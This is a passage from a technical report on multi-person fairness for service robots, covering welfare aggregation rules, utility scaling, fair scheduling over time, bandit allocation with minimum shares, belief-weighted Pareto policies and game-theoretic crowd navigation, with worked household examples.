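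A robot that estimates utilities will almost never find that Chen is exactly indifferent, so Ana and Ben will almost never get to break a tie. If it estimates Chen's utilities for two plans at 6.01 and 6.00, it chooses the first because of a difference that is probably noise, and a slightly different estimate the next day reverses the decision. The designer can treat small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking inconsistent. With a threshold of 0.5, a plan worth 6.0 to Chen ties with one worth 6.4, which ties with one worth 6.8, but the 6.8 plan beats the 6.0 plan.

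### When the scale changes

All the numerical results so far depend on the common scale stipulated for the household. As Nash explains, if u describes a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. The robot can therefore choose any unit and zero point for each person's scale without contradicting anything that person does. The next table shows how these choices affect which task the robot picks. Each cell gives the results for vacuuming, cooking and laundry, in that order.

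| Change | Sum | Lowest | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19, 18, 15: vacuuming | 0, 3, 5: laundry | 0, 168, 125: cooking |
| Chen's utilities doubled | 19, 26, 20: cooking | 0, 3, 5: laundry | 0, 336, 250: cooking |
| Ben's utilities doubled | 28, 21, 20: vacuuming | 0, 6, 5: cooking | 0, 336, 250: cooking |
| 6 added to all of Chen's utilities | 25, 24, 21: vacuuming | 6, 3, 5: vacuuming | 0, 168, 125: cooking |

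Doubling Chen's utilities switches a robot that maximizes the sum from vacuuming to cooking. Doubling Ben's switches a robot that uses the worst-off rule from folding laundry to cooking, although Ben would rather it folded laundry. Adding 6 to all of Chen's utilities switches the worst-off rule's choice to vacuuming, because Chen no longer appears badly off even when the robot does nothing useful for Chen. This addition doesn't change the sum's ranking, which depends only on gains and losses.

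The product picks cooking every time, because doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every plan, and subtracting the benchmark cancels any change to the zero point. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026), which studies how people sort themselves into groups, points out that people therefore cannot gain by inflating all their numbers, as they can under the sum. They may still gain by exaggerating some numbers more than others.

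The drawback of this stability is that the product would lead to the same choice even if the robot had good reason to believe that the free hour mattered twice as much to Chen as the table suggests.

### Putting people on one scale

A robot that uses the sum or the worst-off rule needs to put people's utilities on a common scale. The simplest method rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1. The household's sums are then 2.00 for vacuuming, 2.03 for cooking and 1.68 for laundry, so the robot cooks. If each person's utilities instead add up to 1, as Fickinger and colleagues assume, the sums are 0.98, 1.11 and 0.91, and the robot still cooks.

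*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses a third method to combine stakeholders' views on who should receive donor hearts. It represents each person's priorities as a list of weights, scales each list so that the squares of its weights add up to 1, and averages the lists. The paper presents this as one of several possible methods. The robot also cooks if we apply this method to the utilities of the chores (1.60, 1.66 and 1.38).

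In the table, Ana has more at stake than Chen, and all three methods overturn the original result by removing most of that difference. They assume that the options matter about equally to everyone, which is a fair starting point only for people the robot knows nothing about.

With equal ranges, the robot's choice also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the robot could spend the hour ironing Chen's work clothes, which is worth 10 to Chen and nothing to Ana or Ben. Chen's range is now 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 8, so cooking counts as only 0.8 for Chen. Cooking's total falls to 1.83 while vacuuming's stays at 2.00, so the robot vacuums instead of cooking. Adding an option Chen prefers has left Chen with nothing. Hall and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that equal ranges violate independence and are open to manipulation.

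Equal ranges worked better in an early system that served many people at once. In the early 2000s, the roboticists Dezhen Song and Ken Goldberg studied how to control one robotic camera when many online users wanted to point it at different things. Each user drew a rectangle around what they wanted to see. The system measured their satisfaction with a possible camera frame as

satisfaction = area of overlap / larger of the two areas

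where the two areas are those of the user's rectangle and the frame. A perfect match scores 1. A frame that misses the rectangle scores 0, and one that shows it from too far away scores something in between. The system then chose the frame with the highest total satisfaction. For a fixed number of zoom levels, the time needed by their exact method grew with the square of the number of users. Later work let motion detectors submit requests as well and accepted slightly worse frames in return for faster computation.

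The camera avoided much of the scale problem because the computer could calculate satisfaction from the rectangles, without asking people how much they cared, but it still needed a rule for combining their satisfactions. Suppose Ana and Ben ask for the same view of a nest and Chen asks for an equally large view right beside it. A frame on the nest gives satisfactions of 1, 1 and 0, while a frame twice as large that covers both views gives everyone 0.5. The sum rule picks the nest, by 2 to 1.5, and Chen sees nothing. The product and worst-off rules both pick the wider frame. Calculating satisfaction from the rectangles would also give a user with a scientific reason for watching the nest no more weight than someone who was just curious.

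The robot could measure everyone's gains in a shared unit instead of rescaling the numbers. For example, it could ask how many minutes of their own housework people would do in exchange for having a chore done. This assumes that giving up a minute is equally hard for everyone. If Chen has one free hour a day and Ana has five, Chen may offer fewer minutes than Ana even when the chore matters more to Chen. Minutes of waiting are easier to measure and harder to misreport, but they only partly reflect what people care about.

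Money has the same weakness, since a richer person can offer more for the same benefit, but it lets people compensate each other. Nash showed that if money is worth about the same to both bargainers over the amounts involved, they should choose the plan with the highest total and split the profit equally. If the household's utilities were in euros and Nash's result held for three people, the robot would vacuum, Ana would pay about €3.67 and Ben about €2.67, and Chen would receive €6.33, so each would gain €6.33. Most families would probably find this a strange way to settle housework.

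Other proposals try to compare well-being more directly. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends a unit suggested by the economist Francis Edgeworth: the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. This treats every noticeable step as equally important, so someone who notices finer differences would have more steps to count. A household robot also has no obvious way to measure these steps.

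Harsanyi thinks that philosophers and economists have exaggerated the difficulty of comparing different people's utilities. When people decide which friend should get a spare concert ticket, they ask who would enjoy it most, and they don't consider the question meaningless. He suggests that everyone's utility depends on their circumstances and on personal characteristics such as upbringing and experience, according to psychological laws that are the same for all. Someone who knew those laws could compare any two people's utilities. We know them only poorly, so Harsanyi expects significant errors, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but he argues that these errors don't make the comparisons meaningless.

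A robot could make modest use of this idea. For example, it might learn that missing a meal is worse for people who have just worked all night, and so give more weight to Chen's wish for a cooked meal. But it would have to learn this from people's own reports or from other people's judgements about them. The household might well disagree with the result, so the robot should at least be able to show them what it assumed.

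### Matching the rule to the information

Hall and colleagues recommend deciding which comparisons between people are justified before choosing a rule, and reporting both decisions. In an ordinary home, this favors starting with the Nash product, because the robot will seldom know how one person's scale relates to another's. Basic needs are a reasonable exception, because it is usually clear who has gone without food or sleep, even when the robot can't tell how much each person minds a dusty floor.

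| Rule | Information needed | Typical failure | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Comparable gains and losses, and a weight for each person | The same person can lose out every time | Costs in a shared unit, such as minutes of waiting |
| Worst-off rule | Comparable levels of well-being | Gives up large gains to avoid a small loss to one person | Basic needs such as food, sleep and safety |
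| Nash product | Each person's utilities on their own scale, and a benchmark | Rejects any plan that leaves one person with no gain, and favours people with good alternatives | Everyday tasks among people of equal standing |
| Voting | Rankings, or only first choices | Ignores how strongly people feel | Minor choices with similar stakes for everyone |
| Strict priority | An agreed order, and the rankings of those at the top | A trivial wish outweighs a serious one | Limited matters on which the others accept someone's authority |

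## Planning over time: uncertainty, turns and shifting priorities

In the household example, each welfare rule scored a single hour, and the robot knew exactly what every chore was worth to everyone. In practice, luck can make a plan turn out well for one person and badly for another, and the robot will have another free hour tomorrow. Both facts can change which plan is fairest, even under the same rule.

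### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the robot's help this evening. Under plan P, the robot tosses a coin and spends the evening helping the winner, which is worth 10 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Under plan Q, it divides the evening between them. This is worth only 4 to each, because the robot loses time switching between jobs. A robot that wants to protect whoever does worst can compare the plans by either of these measures:

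lowest expected utility = min(E[u_Ana], E[u_Ben])

expected lowest utility = E[min(u_Ana, u_Ben)]

E stands for the expected value.

| Plan | Lowest expected utility | Expected lowest utility |
|---|---|---|
| P: toss a coin | 5 | 0 |
| Q: divide the evening | 4 | 4 |

Before the toss, Ana and Ben each expect 5 from plan P, so a robot that maximises the lowest expected utility tosses the coin. But however the coin lands, one of them ends up with 0, so a robot that maximises the expected lowest utility divides the evening. In *On Fairness in Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Zhang and Shah (2015) define both measures for plans with many steps and prove that the expected lowest utility is never higher than the lowest expected utility. This holds because the lowest utility in any outcome is at most Ana's, so its average is at most her average, and the same is true for Ben.

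The argument for fair chances is that Ana and Ben would both choose the coin toss if the robot asked them beforehand, so dividing the evening overrules them both for an equality neither requested. Chances also matter when the robot can't divide its help. Tossing a coin and always helping Ana both have an expected lowest utility of 0, so a robot that used only this measure would have no reason to toss the coin.

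The case for fair outcomes is that the loser gets 0, even though their expected utility was 5. This matters most when 0 means going without something essential. Zhang and Shah, for example, think flipping a coin may be inappropriate when patients need the same critical medical equipment. They also recommend the expected lowest utility when people's results combine into a shared one, as on an assembly line whose output depends on its slowest station. They recommend the lowest expected utility instead when decisions repeat and each person cares about their own long-run average, as when customers share a cloud computing service.

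The choice is less stark when the same dispute comes up every evening, because luck partly evens out. After two evenings, the expected lowest total is 5 with coin tosses and 8 with divided evenings. After 16 evenings it is 64.3 with coin tosses and 64 with divided evenings, and coin tosses give the higher figure from then on. A household could settle a nightly dispute by coin toss and expect fairly equal results within a few weeks, but this doesn't help with a decision that comes up only once.

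### Taking turns

The household can take turns instead of relying on chance to even things out. If the robot helps Ana today and Ben tomorrow, each gets 10 over the two days, compared with 8 if it divides both evenings between them. Taking turns is better here because a divided evening is worth 4 to each person, less than half the value of a full one. If a divided evening were worth 6 to each person, dividing both evenings would give each of them 12, compared with 10 from taking turns.

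Taking turns can also replace the free-hour lottery, in which the robot vacuumed with a probability of 35% and otherwise cooked. Over three days, the robot can vacuum on one day and cook on the other two, which nearly matches those proportions without a random draw.

| Schedule for three days | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry every day | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Vacuum once and cook twice | 24 | 15 | 16 |
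| Let each person pick the chore for one day | 27 | 21 | 8 |

When each person picks the task for one day, Ana and Ben both pick vacuuming and Chen picks cooking. Everyone has the same number of turns, but Chen gets far less of what he or she wants than the others. Taking turns favours people who want the same thing, so a robot that counts turns should also check how much each person benefits.

Adding up outcomes across days assumes that a good day makes up for a bad one, which isn't true for urgent needs. If Chen comes home hungry after a night shift, a meal tomorrow doesn't replace the one Chen missed today, and two patients can't take turns getting pain relief.

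Taking turns also works badly for people who leave early. Suppose Ben has the second evening but will have left by then with probability q. Waiting for his turn is worth 10 × (1 − q) to him, and two divided evenings are worth 4 + 4 × (1 − q). He does better with divided evenings if q is above one third. The robot could let him go first, but then Ana risks losing her turn to a breakdown or a change of plans.

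Even if everyone stays, a plan can be unfair in its timing while giving everyone equal totals. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but under the first, country B receives none for two months, and people there may fall ill in the meantime.

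The designer therefore has to decide when to check for fairness. Alamdari and colleagues distinguish checking at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, and after particular events, such as each million doses. Checking every evening would rule out taking turns, because somebody gets 0 on each evening of the alternating plan. The two evenings' lowest utilities therefore add up to 0, compared with 8 for divided evenings. Zhang and Shah recommend step-by-step fairness only where people are short-sighted and need fairness at every decision, because it can lower both the overall result and what individuals get. But checking only long-run totals also has a drawback. In their traffic-light example, frequent changes slow the traffic, so a policy that is fair in the long run may leave some drivers waiting at a red light for a very long time. For ordinary housework, a weekly check seems a sensible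 compromise.

A robot that takes turns also needs a memory, because it can't tell whose turn it is if the planner's state describes only the room. Alamdari and colleagues show how adding a record of the past to the state lets standard planning methods handle fairness over time. When two people alternate, the robot only has to remember who went last. But if it keeps a tally of up to ten turns for each of three people, there are 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 possible tallies for every state of the room, which makes planning much slower.

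### Computing a fair plan

In a real home, the robot's actions also change what it can do later, so it can't simply compare a few schedules. Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, developed methods for finding a fair policy in such cases. They maximise

W = lowest expected total + (ε / n) × sum of expected totals

where n is the number of people and ε (epsilon) is a very small positive number. In the three-day example, folding laundry every day and the schedule of one vacuuming and two cookings both have a lowest total of 15. The small extra term breaks the tie in favour of the second schedule, which gives Ana and Chen more and costs Ben nothing. Zhang and Shah prove that, with this term, the result is always Pareto-optimal.

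Their basic method is a linear programme, an optimisation in which the objective and all constraints are weighted sums. The unknowns are how often the robot will be in each state and take each action there, with later times counting for less. Each person's expected total is a weighted sum of these frequencies. Because the lowest of these totals can't be written as a weighted sum, the method adds an unknown z that may not exceed anyone's total, and maximises z plus the small extra term. Further constraints ensure that the robot is in each state only as often as its starting point and earlier actions can bring it there. The resulting policy takes each action with a probability equal to that action's frequency in the current state divided by the total for that state.

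The linear programme becomes very large when there are many states or people. Zhang and Shah's faster method treats the problem as a game between a player who picks a policy and an opponent who picks the person whose result will count. The computer solves the game for a few policies and people, then searches the rest for a better reply by either player. If it finds one, it adds it and solves the game again, stopping when neither player has a better reply. To find the best new policy, it only has to maximise a weighted sum of people's results, with more weight on the people the opponent is more likely to pick.

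They tested this on a simulated factory with four work stations that could pass 20 units of a resource to their neighbours. Each station's score counts the partly finished products it processes, and later ones count for less.

| Policy | Station 1 | Station 2 | Station 3 | Station 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 180 | 198 | 216 | 235 | 830 |
| Highest sum | 117 | 184 | 291 | 444 | 1,036 |
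| Fair policy | 251 | 251 | 251 | 251 | 1,002 |

The fair policy more than doubled the lowest score while reducing the total by only 3%, and every station did better than it had without sharing. The linear programme took 22 minutes to find this policy. The game method, combined with an approximation, took 35 seconds and reached a lowest score of 240.

The loss will not be this small in every problem, and the stations were easier to compare than people because their scores were already in the same unit. The policy also equalises the stations' expected results only at the start. The robot does not compensate a station for a later run of bad luck unless the state includes a record of past results.

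A less strict alternative gives everyone some weight. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) uses a generalised Gini function, which ranks people's totals from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, vacuuming once and cooking twice scores 16.8, letting each person pick scores 15.5, and laundry scores 15. Computing the best policy is usually very slow, but Tu and colleagues found that when everyone's part of the problem is identical, fast algorithms for maximising the sum can solve it. This works because a robot that treats interchangeable people alike gives them all the same expected total, so maximising the sum also maximises each person's total. The result does not cover Ana, Ben and Chen, who are not interchangeable.

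### Guaranteeing everyone a minimum share

A robot may also have to learn who makes good use of its help. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, consider a factory robot that brings parts to an experienced worker and a slower beginner. The usual model is a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who repeatedly chooses between slot machines without knowing which pays best. Here, each worker corresponds to a machine. A standard algorithm gives the next turn to the person with the highest score:

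score = average past performance + 2 × √(ln T / n)

T is the total number of turns and n is the number this person has had. The second term is a bonus for people the robot knows little about. Over a long task, a robot using this algorithm gives almost every turn to the stronger person.

Claure and colleagues prevent this by reserving turns. With two people and a minimum share of 25%, the robot works in blocks of four turns. The first turn in each block goes to one person, the third goes to the other, and the remaining two go to whoever has the higher score. After t turns, nobody's share can be more than 1/t below the minimum. Another version picks people at random and guarantees the minimum only on average.

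They also proved that the robot learns efficiently, in that its expected loss, compared with always picking the best person in the unreserved turns, grows more slowly than the number of turns. This comparison leaves out what the team loses by reserving turns. If the stronger person scores 0.6 per turn and the weaker one 0.3, each turn reserved for the weaker person still lowers the team's score by 0.3.

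Claure and colleagues had pairs of online participants play a shared game of Tetris. In each of 30 turns, the algorithm gave one player control of seven blocks. The study compared versions that guaranteed each player at least 25%, 33% or 50% of the turns, and analysed data from 282 people. The player who did worse in each pair trusted the system significantly more with a 33% minimum than with a 25% minimum (p = 0.037). These players' trust was also higher with equal turns than with the 25% minimum, but not significantly (p = 0.061).

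The evidence for an effect on trust is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. The paper gives p = 0.025 for the overall comparison of the three groups, but its test statistic, F(2,138) = 3.172, corresponds to about 0.045. Ratings of fairness did not differ significantly between the three minimum shares, but with the 25% minimum, weaker players rated their own allocation as less fair than stronger players did (3.97 compared with 4.82 out of 7). Some participants thought it reasonable to give the better player more turns in a game where the aim was a high team score.

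Team scores did not differ significantly either, and the median was highest with equal turns. Claure and colleagues suggest that weaker players may have made less effort when they got fewer turns. The small difference in shares may also matter. With T = 30, a player who has had 11 turns gets a bonus of 1.11 and one who has had 19 gets 0.85, so the stronger player must outperform the weaker one by about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 to get even that far ahead. In pilot sessions, the algorithm without any minimum divided the blocks much as it did with the 25% minimum, so Claure and colleagues left that condition out. The study therefore provides little evidence of how people react when a robot almost ignores them, and it involved no physical robot.

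In *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, Claure, Kim and colleagues (2022) used another Tetris experiment to study how allocation affects performance and relations between teammates. Lab Manager reports that equal turns led to a worse average score than unequal ones, and that participants reacted in much the same way whether a person or an AI system allocated the turns. According to Cosmos' *Unfair! When AI-controlled Tetris turns sour*, 232 people took part, and players who got fewer turns found their teammate less likeable, even when they knew an algorithm had made the decision. If the same happens at home, a robot that keeps favouring Ana could make Ben think less of Ana as well as of the robot.

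The timing of unequal treatment can also affect how fair a robot seems. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) had 40 people play the video game *Space Invaders* against one robot while a second robot helped one side or the other. In two of the three rounds, the helper favoured one side during either the first or the second half of the game. Participants' judgements of its fairness changed during the interaction and depended on when the unequal help came. A robot that helps people in turn may therefore seem unfair halfway through, even if everyone gets equal help in the end. However, the competitor was a robot, and people may react differently when another person gets the help.

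### When people disagree about what will happen

People who share a robot may also have different beliefs. Critch and Russell show that this changes how the robot should weigh each person's interests. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

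Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. An even split would give each of them 20, so both prefer the bet.

A robot with fixed weights can't offer them this. Once it sees the cake, giving all of it to Alice is worth 30 times her weight, giving all of it to Bob is worth 30 times his, and splitting it is worth 20 (if the weights add up to 1). Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Alice if her weight is above two thirds, gives it all to Bob if her weight is below one third, and otherwise splits it. Critch and Russell also check the cases where two options tie, and show that at least one person always expects less than 27.

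To find the right rule, we can start before anyone has seen the cake. As with Harsanyi's theorem, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities, but now each person's expectation uses their own beliefs:

w_A × E_A[u_A] + w_B × E_B[u_B]

Alice's expected utility is her probability of red times what she gets if the cake is red, plus her probability of green times what she gets if it is green. Bob's has the same form. What the robot does with a red cake affects only the terms for red, so it should maximise

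w_A × P_A(red) × u_A + w_B × P_B(red) × u_B

If the weights start out equal, seeing a red cake changes their ratio to 0.9 to 0.1, or nine to one. Alice's weight is now well above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, the ratio would be 1.5 to 1 and the robot would split the cake. They would also want this, because the bet would then be worth only 18 to each.

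Critch and Russell prove that the same holds for any number of people and steps:

current weight = starting weight × probability the person gave to what the robot has observed

The probability accounts for the actions the robot has taken. The robot also has to use each person's own beliefs, updated with its observations, to judge how well an action serves that person. If everyone has the same beliefs, all the weights change by the same factor, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights. Like Harsanyi's theorem, the rule does not specify the starting weights. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a policy that serves only one person is also Pareto-optimal, and that a policy that follows the theorem may leave somebody worse off than if they had not agreed to share the robot.

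The argument depends on people agreeing to the policy in advance. Once Bob sees a red cake, he would rather have half of it and has reason to reopen the agreement. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if people remain willing to honour them after losing the bet. In a home, Bob could switch the robot off. Alice may anticipate this and refuse the bet, since she would lose if the cake is green and not get the whole cake if it is red. A child or new carer who arrives later will not have agreed to the policy.

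The theorem also assumes that people know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own, which Critch and Russell call a critical assumption. If Alice learns that Bob is 90% sure of green, she should wonder whether he has seen the box. Many household disagreements arise because one person knows something that another doesn't. In those cases, the robot does better to help them share the information than to settle a bet between them. Critch suggests that people might trade some of their weight for information. The robot would also have to find out what people believe, and they may have reasons to misreport it. Neither paper tests the theorem with people.

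Even if these assumptions hold, the bet leaves one person with no cake. It looks good to both only because they hold conflicting beliefs about the cake's colour, which can't both be right. Whatever the colour, their utilities add up to 30, compared with 40 (20 each) for an even split. Under any single probability that the cake is red, at least one of them has an expected utility below 20. Defenders can reply that Alice and Bob are adults who both wanted the bet, and that a robot that refuses it puts its own judgement above theirs. That reply is convincing for a cake, but less so when the stakes are higher or the bet is hidden in the robot's software.

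Suppose the robot gives Rosa and her carer Tom equal weight. Rosa thinks she has a 5% chance of falling on a walk in the garden, while Tom thinks the chance is 30%. If she walks and falls, then under the theorem the robot multiplies her weight by 0.05 and Tom's by 0.30. Her share of the total weight drops from 50% to 14% just when she most needs help. If she instead completes ten walks safely and neither revises their estimate, Tom's share drops to about 4.5%. He would lose less if he revised his estimate as the walks went well. The changed weights apply to everything Rosa and Tom want from the robot, including things unrelated to falls.

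The designer could limit such shifts by giving everyone a minimum weight, much as the bandit gives everyone a minimum share. If nobody's weight could fall below 40%, the robot would split the cake whatever its colour. Alice and Bob would each expect 7 less utility, by their own estimates, but both would be sure of getting some cake. They might reasonably prefer to bet on a cake, but a person's care after a fall should not depend on how well they predicted the fall.

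## Moving among people who react to the robot and to one another

To carry out any plan, the robot has to cross rooms and corridors that other people are using. Most of these people are bystanders, so the robot mainly needs to predict where they will walk, how they will react to it, and how long it would delay them.

### The freezing robot problem

A simple planner predicts each person's path separately, treats those paths as blocked, and looks for a way through the remaining space. In a crowd, once the surroundings become complicated enough, such a planner judges every path forward to be unsafe and the robot stops, even if people around it are getting through. Trautman and Krause (2010) describe this in *Unfreezing the robot* and call it the freezing robot problem.

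Part of the cause is uncertainty about where people will be. If the robot knows people's walking speed only to within 0.3 metres per second, it can be wrong about their position by 0.3 metres after one second and by 1.5 metres after five. The further it looks ahead, the larger the areas where people might be, until those areas cover the room. Many researchers therefore tried to predict each person's movements more precisely.

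Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect predictions would not be enough. Suppose Ana and Ben are walking side by side towards the robot in a corridor 2 metres wide. Each is half a metre wide, with 40 cm between them and 30 cm between each of them and the wall. A robot half a metre wide doesn't fit through any of these gaps, so if it treats their paths as fixed, it has to stop or back away. But if they each moved 15 cm towards the wall, the middle gap would be 70 cm and the robot could pass. People constantly make room for each other like this, but if the planner doesn't expect it, each extra person can only reduce the space it thinks is available.

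### Predicting everyone together

The robot therefore has to predict how people will respond to it. It could choose a path and predict everyone else's paths given that choice, roughly as Dragan's merging car did. Trautman rejects this for crowds because it assumes that the robot can control everyone, and a robot that expects people to get out of its way would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts all the paths together:

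P(all paths) ∝ product over agents of P(agent's own path) × product over pairs and times of (1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²))

Here d is the distance between two agents at a given moment, α (alpha) sets how strongly the model rules out collisions, and h sets how much space people keep. With α = 0.99 and h = 0.5 metres, the last factor is 0.01 for two agents in the same place, 0.40 when they are half a metre apart, and 0.99 at 1.5 metres. Combinations of paths that bring people too close become very unlikely, and those in which Ana and Ben move apart become more likely. The robot follows its own path in the most probable combination and recalculates as it observes more. If Ana keeps walking straight at it, the evidence eventually outweighs the expectation that she will make room, and the robot goes around her.

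Trautman tested this at lunchtime in a Caltech cafeteria, where a robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second had to travel 6 metres through the crowd. He counted a run as unsafe if he had to stop the robot because a collision looked imminent. A planner that predicted people separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the joint model. A joint model with cruder predictions of individuals was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, which suggests that expecting people to make room mattered more than predicting each of them well.

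The difference between 63% and 19% overstates the benefit, because the planner that predicted people separately also faced denser crowds. If the joint planner had met the same mix of densities and kept its own failure rate at each, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, both planners failed consistently. A third planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed whenever a collision seemed likely, made almost no progress above 0.55 people per square metre.

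### Who waits at a doorway

A robot that expects people to make room for it still has to decide whether to go first. Suppose it meets two people at a doorway. If it waits, it loses 4 seconds, and if it goes first, each of them loses 1.5 seconds. With equal weights, the robot goes first, because the people lose 3 seconds in total, which is less than 4. If the designer counts people's time double, the robot waits, because their loss then counts as 6 seconds. With only one person, the robot goes first under either weighting, because that person's loss counts as 1.5 or 3 seconds.

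The robot's 4-second wait matters only to the people it serves. If it is bringing Chen a meal, Chen waits 4 seconds longer. If it is returning to its charger, the delay may not matter to anybody, and the robot should wait even if only one person needs to pass.

Counting bystanders' time can also make the robot freeze again. With equal weights, it waits for a group of three, because going first would delay them by a total of 4.5 seconds, while waiting delays the robot by 4. If another three people arrive whenever the doorway clears, and the robot considers only the next 4 seconds each time, it never gets through. It should estimate the whole wait instead. If it expects three such groups, waiting would take 12 seconds, so it should go ahead of the first.

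### Planning as a dynamic game

The people at the doorway are also deciding what to do, so the robot can plan its movement as a dynamic game. Each agent has its own cost, which adds up over time:

J_i = sum over time of g_i(everyone's positions and speeds, everyone's actions)

*Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of three people who want to swap places in a narrow hallway. Each person's cost rises if they get too close to a wall, come within a metre of someone else, turn or accelerate hard, or finish far from their goal.

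In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own action. Suppose Ana is the only person at the doorway, and she and the robot lose 10 seconds each if they block each other and 5 each if both hesitate. The table shows the seconds each loses, with the robot's listed first.

| | Ana goes | Ana waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | 10, 10 | 0, 1.5 |
| Robot waits | 4, 0 | 5, 5 |

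The robot going while Ana waits is an equilibrium, and so is Ana going while the robot waits. The robot does not know which of these Ana expects, so it minimises its own delay by going only if it estimates the probability that she will go at below 45%.

Real movement has far too many possible paths to list in a table. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' solver starts with a guess at everyone's strategy and works out the resulting paths. Near those paths, it approximates the equations of motion with linear ones and the costs with quadratic ones, which gives a simpler game that it can solve exactly. It then moves everyone's strategy a small step towards that solution and repeats until the paths stop changing. The result is an equilibrium of the final approximation, though not always of the original game.

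The solver is not guaranteed to converge, but in the hallway game it failed from only 6 of 500 random starting guesses. Almost all the solutions fell into three groups, which differed in who made room for whom. The robot's starting guess can therefore determine whom it expects to give way. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that lets the user choose among equilibria by setting an overall objective. If the objective is the lowest total delay, the robot goes before Ana, because this causes a delay of 1.5 seconds instead of 4. Choosing the objective raises the same questions as choosing a welfare rule for the household. Ana may, however, still act on the other equilibrium.

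*An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019) describes solvers of this kind as scaling well, because computation grows with the cube of the number of agents and the cube of the number of state variables. This is much slower than the exponential growth of a search for a global equilibrium. But each extra person also adds state variables, such as position, direction and speed, so doubling the number of agents can multiply the work by 2³ × 2³ = 64. In a test with one robot and two people, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' solver took less than 50 milliseconds to update the plan. With 64 times the work, a plan for the robot and five people could take about 3 seconds, but the robot in the test replanned every quarter of a second. The robot could save time by leaving out people too far away to affect its next few steps.

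### Estimating people's costs from how they move

A robot that plans this way needs to know other people's costs. In an inverse game, it watches people move and asks which costs would make their movements sensible responses to one another. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, use a related method to estimate how drivers weigh safety against progress. In their example, one driver wants to turn right while another is coming straight on. The first driver waits and the second speeds up. For the first driver, waiting is worth 0.5 in safety and 0.1 in progress, while turning would have been worth −0.9 in safety and 1 in progress. If w is the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on progress, waiting is the best response only if

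0.5w + 0.1(1 − w) ≥ −0.9w + 1(1 − w)

which means that w is at least 0.39.

A single observation therefore leaves a wide range of possible weights. Sarkar and colleagues choose the weights in that range that give the observed action the highest utility. In this example, that puts all the weight on safety, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one driver waiting once. The range also depends on how the driver reasons. If drivers compare only the best outcome of each action, waiting shows that w is at least 0.35. If they compare only the worst outcomes, they would wait whatever their weights, so the robot learns nothing about w. Even so, Sarkar and colleagues found on three datasets that estimating weights from observed driving significantly improved predictions, whichever model of reasoning they used.

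People may also put weight on what happens to others. Psychologists call this social value orientation. Schwarting and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), express it as an angle φ (phi):

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other person's reward

An angle can represent how a driver weighs their own reward against another person's. At 0° the driver cares only about their own reward, at 45° they weigh both equally, and at 90° they care only about the other person's. The car estimates each driver's angle from how they drive and uses it in a game-theoretic model to predict what they will do next. Schwarting and colleagues report that this reduced errors in predicting human drivers' paths by 25%.

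In the doorway game, Ana loses 1.5 seconds by waiting and saves the robot 4. She would prefer to let it pass if her angle is above about 21°, which means she only has to care a little about the robot's delay. But a robot that always goes ahead of considerate people and waits for pushy ones would delay the considerate people every day. The designer can avoid this by using the measured angle only to predict what people will do and deciding separately how much their delays should count.

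### Keeping a plan open

Sometimes the robot doesn't know what a person intends but will probably find out soon. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, describe a car approaching a pedestrian who is crossing to the right but has just looked back to the left. If the car bets on the more likely direction, it may end up on a collision course. If it looks for one path that is safe in both cases, it has to brake hard, because both sides of the road seem blocked. A contingency game instead plans a first stretch that works in both cases and a separate continuation for each. The robot minimises

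sum over intents of P(intent) × cost of the plan for that intent

with the condition that all the plans are identical until a branching time, when it expects to know the intent.

Suppose Ana is equally likely to go through the doorway or walk past it. Driving on delays the robot by 0 seconds if she walks past and 10 if she goes through, or 5 on average. Stopping delays it by 4 seconds either way. Slowing down until her direction is clear delays it by 1 second if she walks past and 4 if she goes through, or 2.5 on average.

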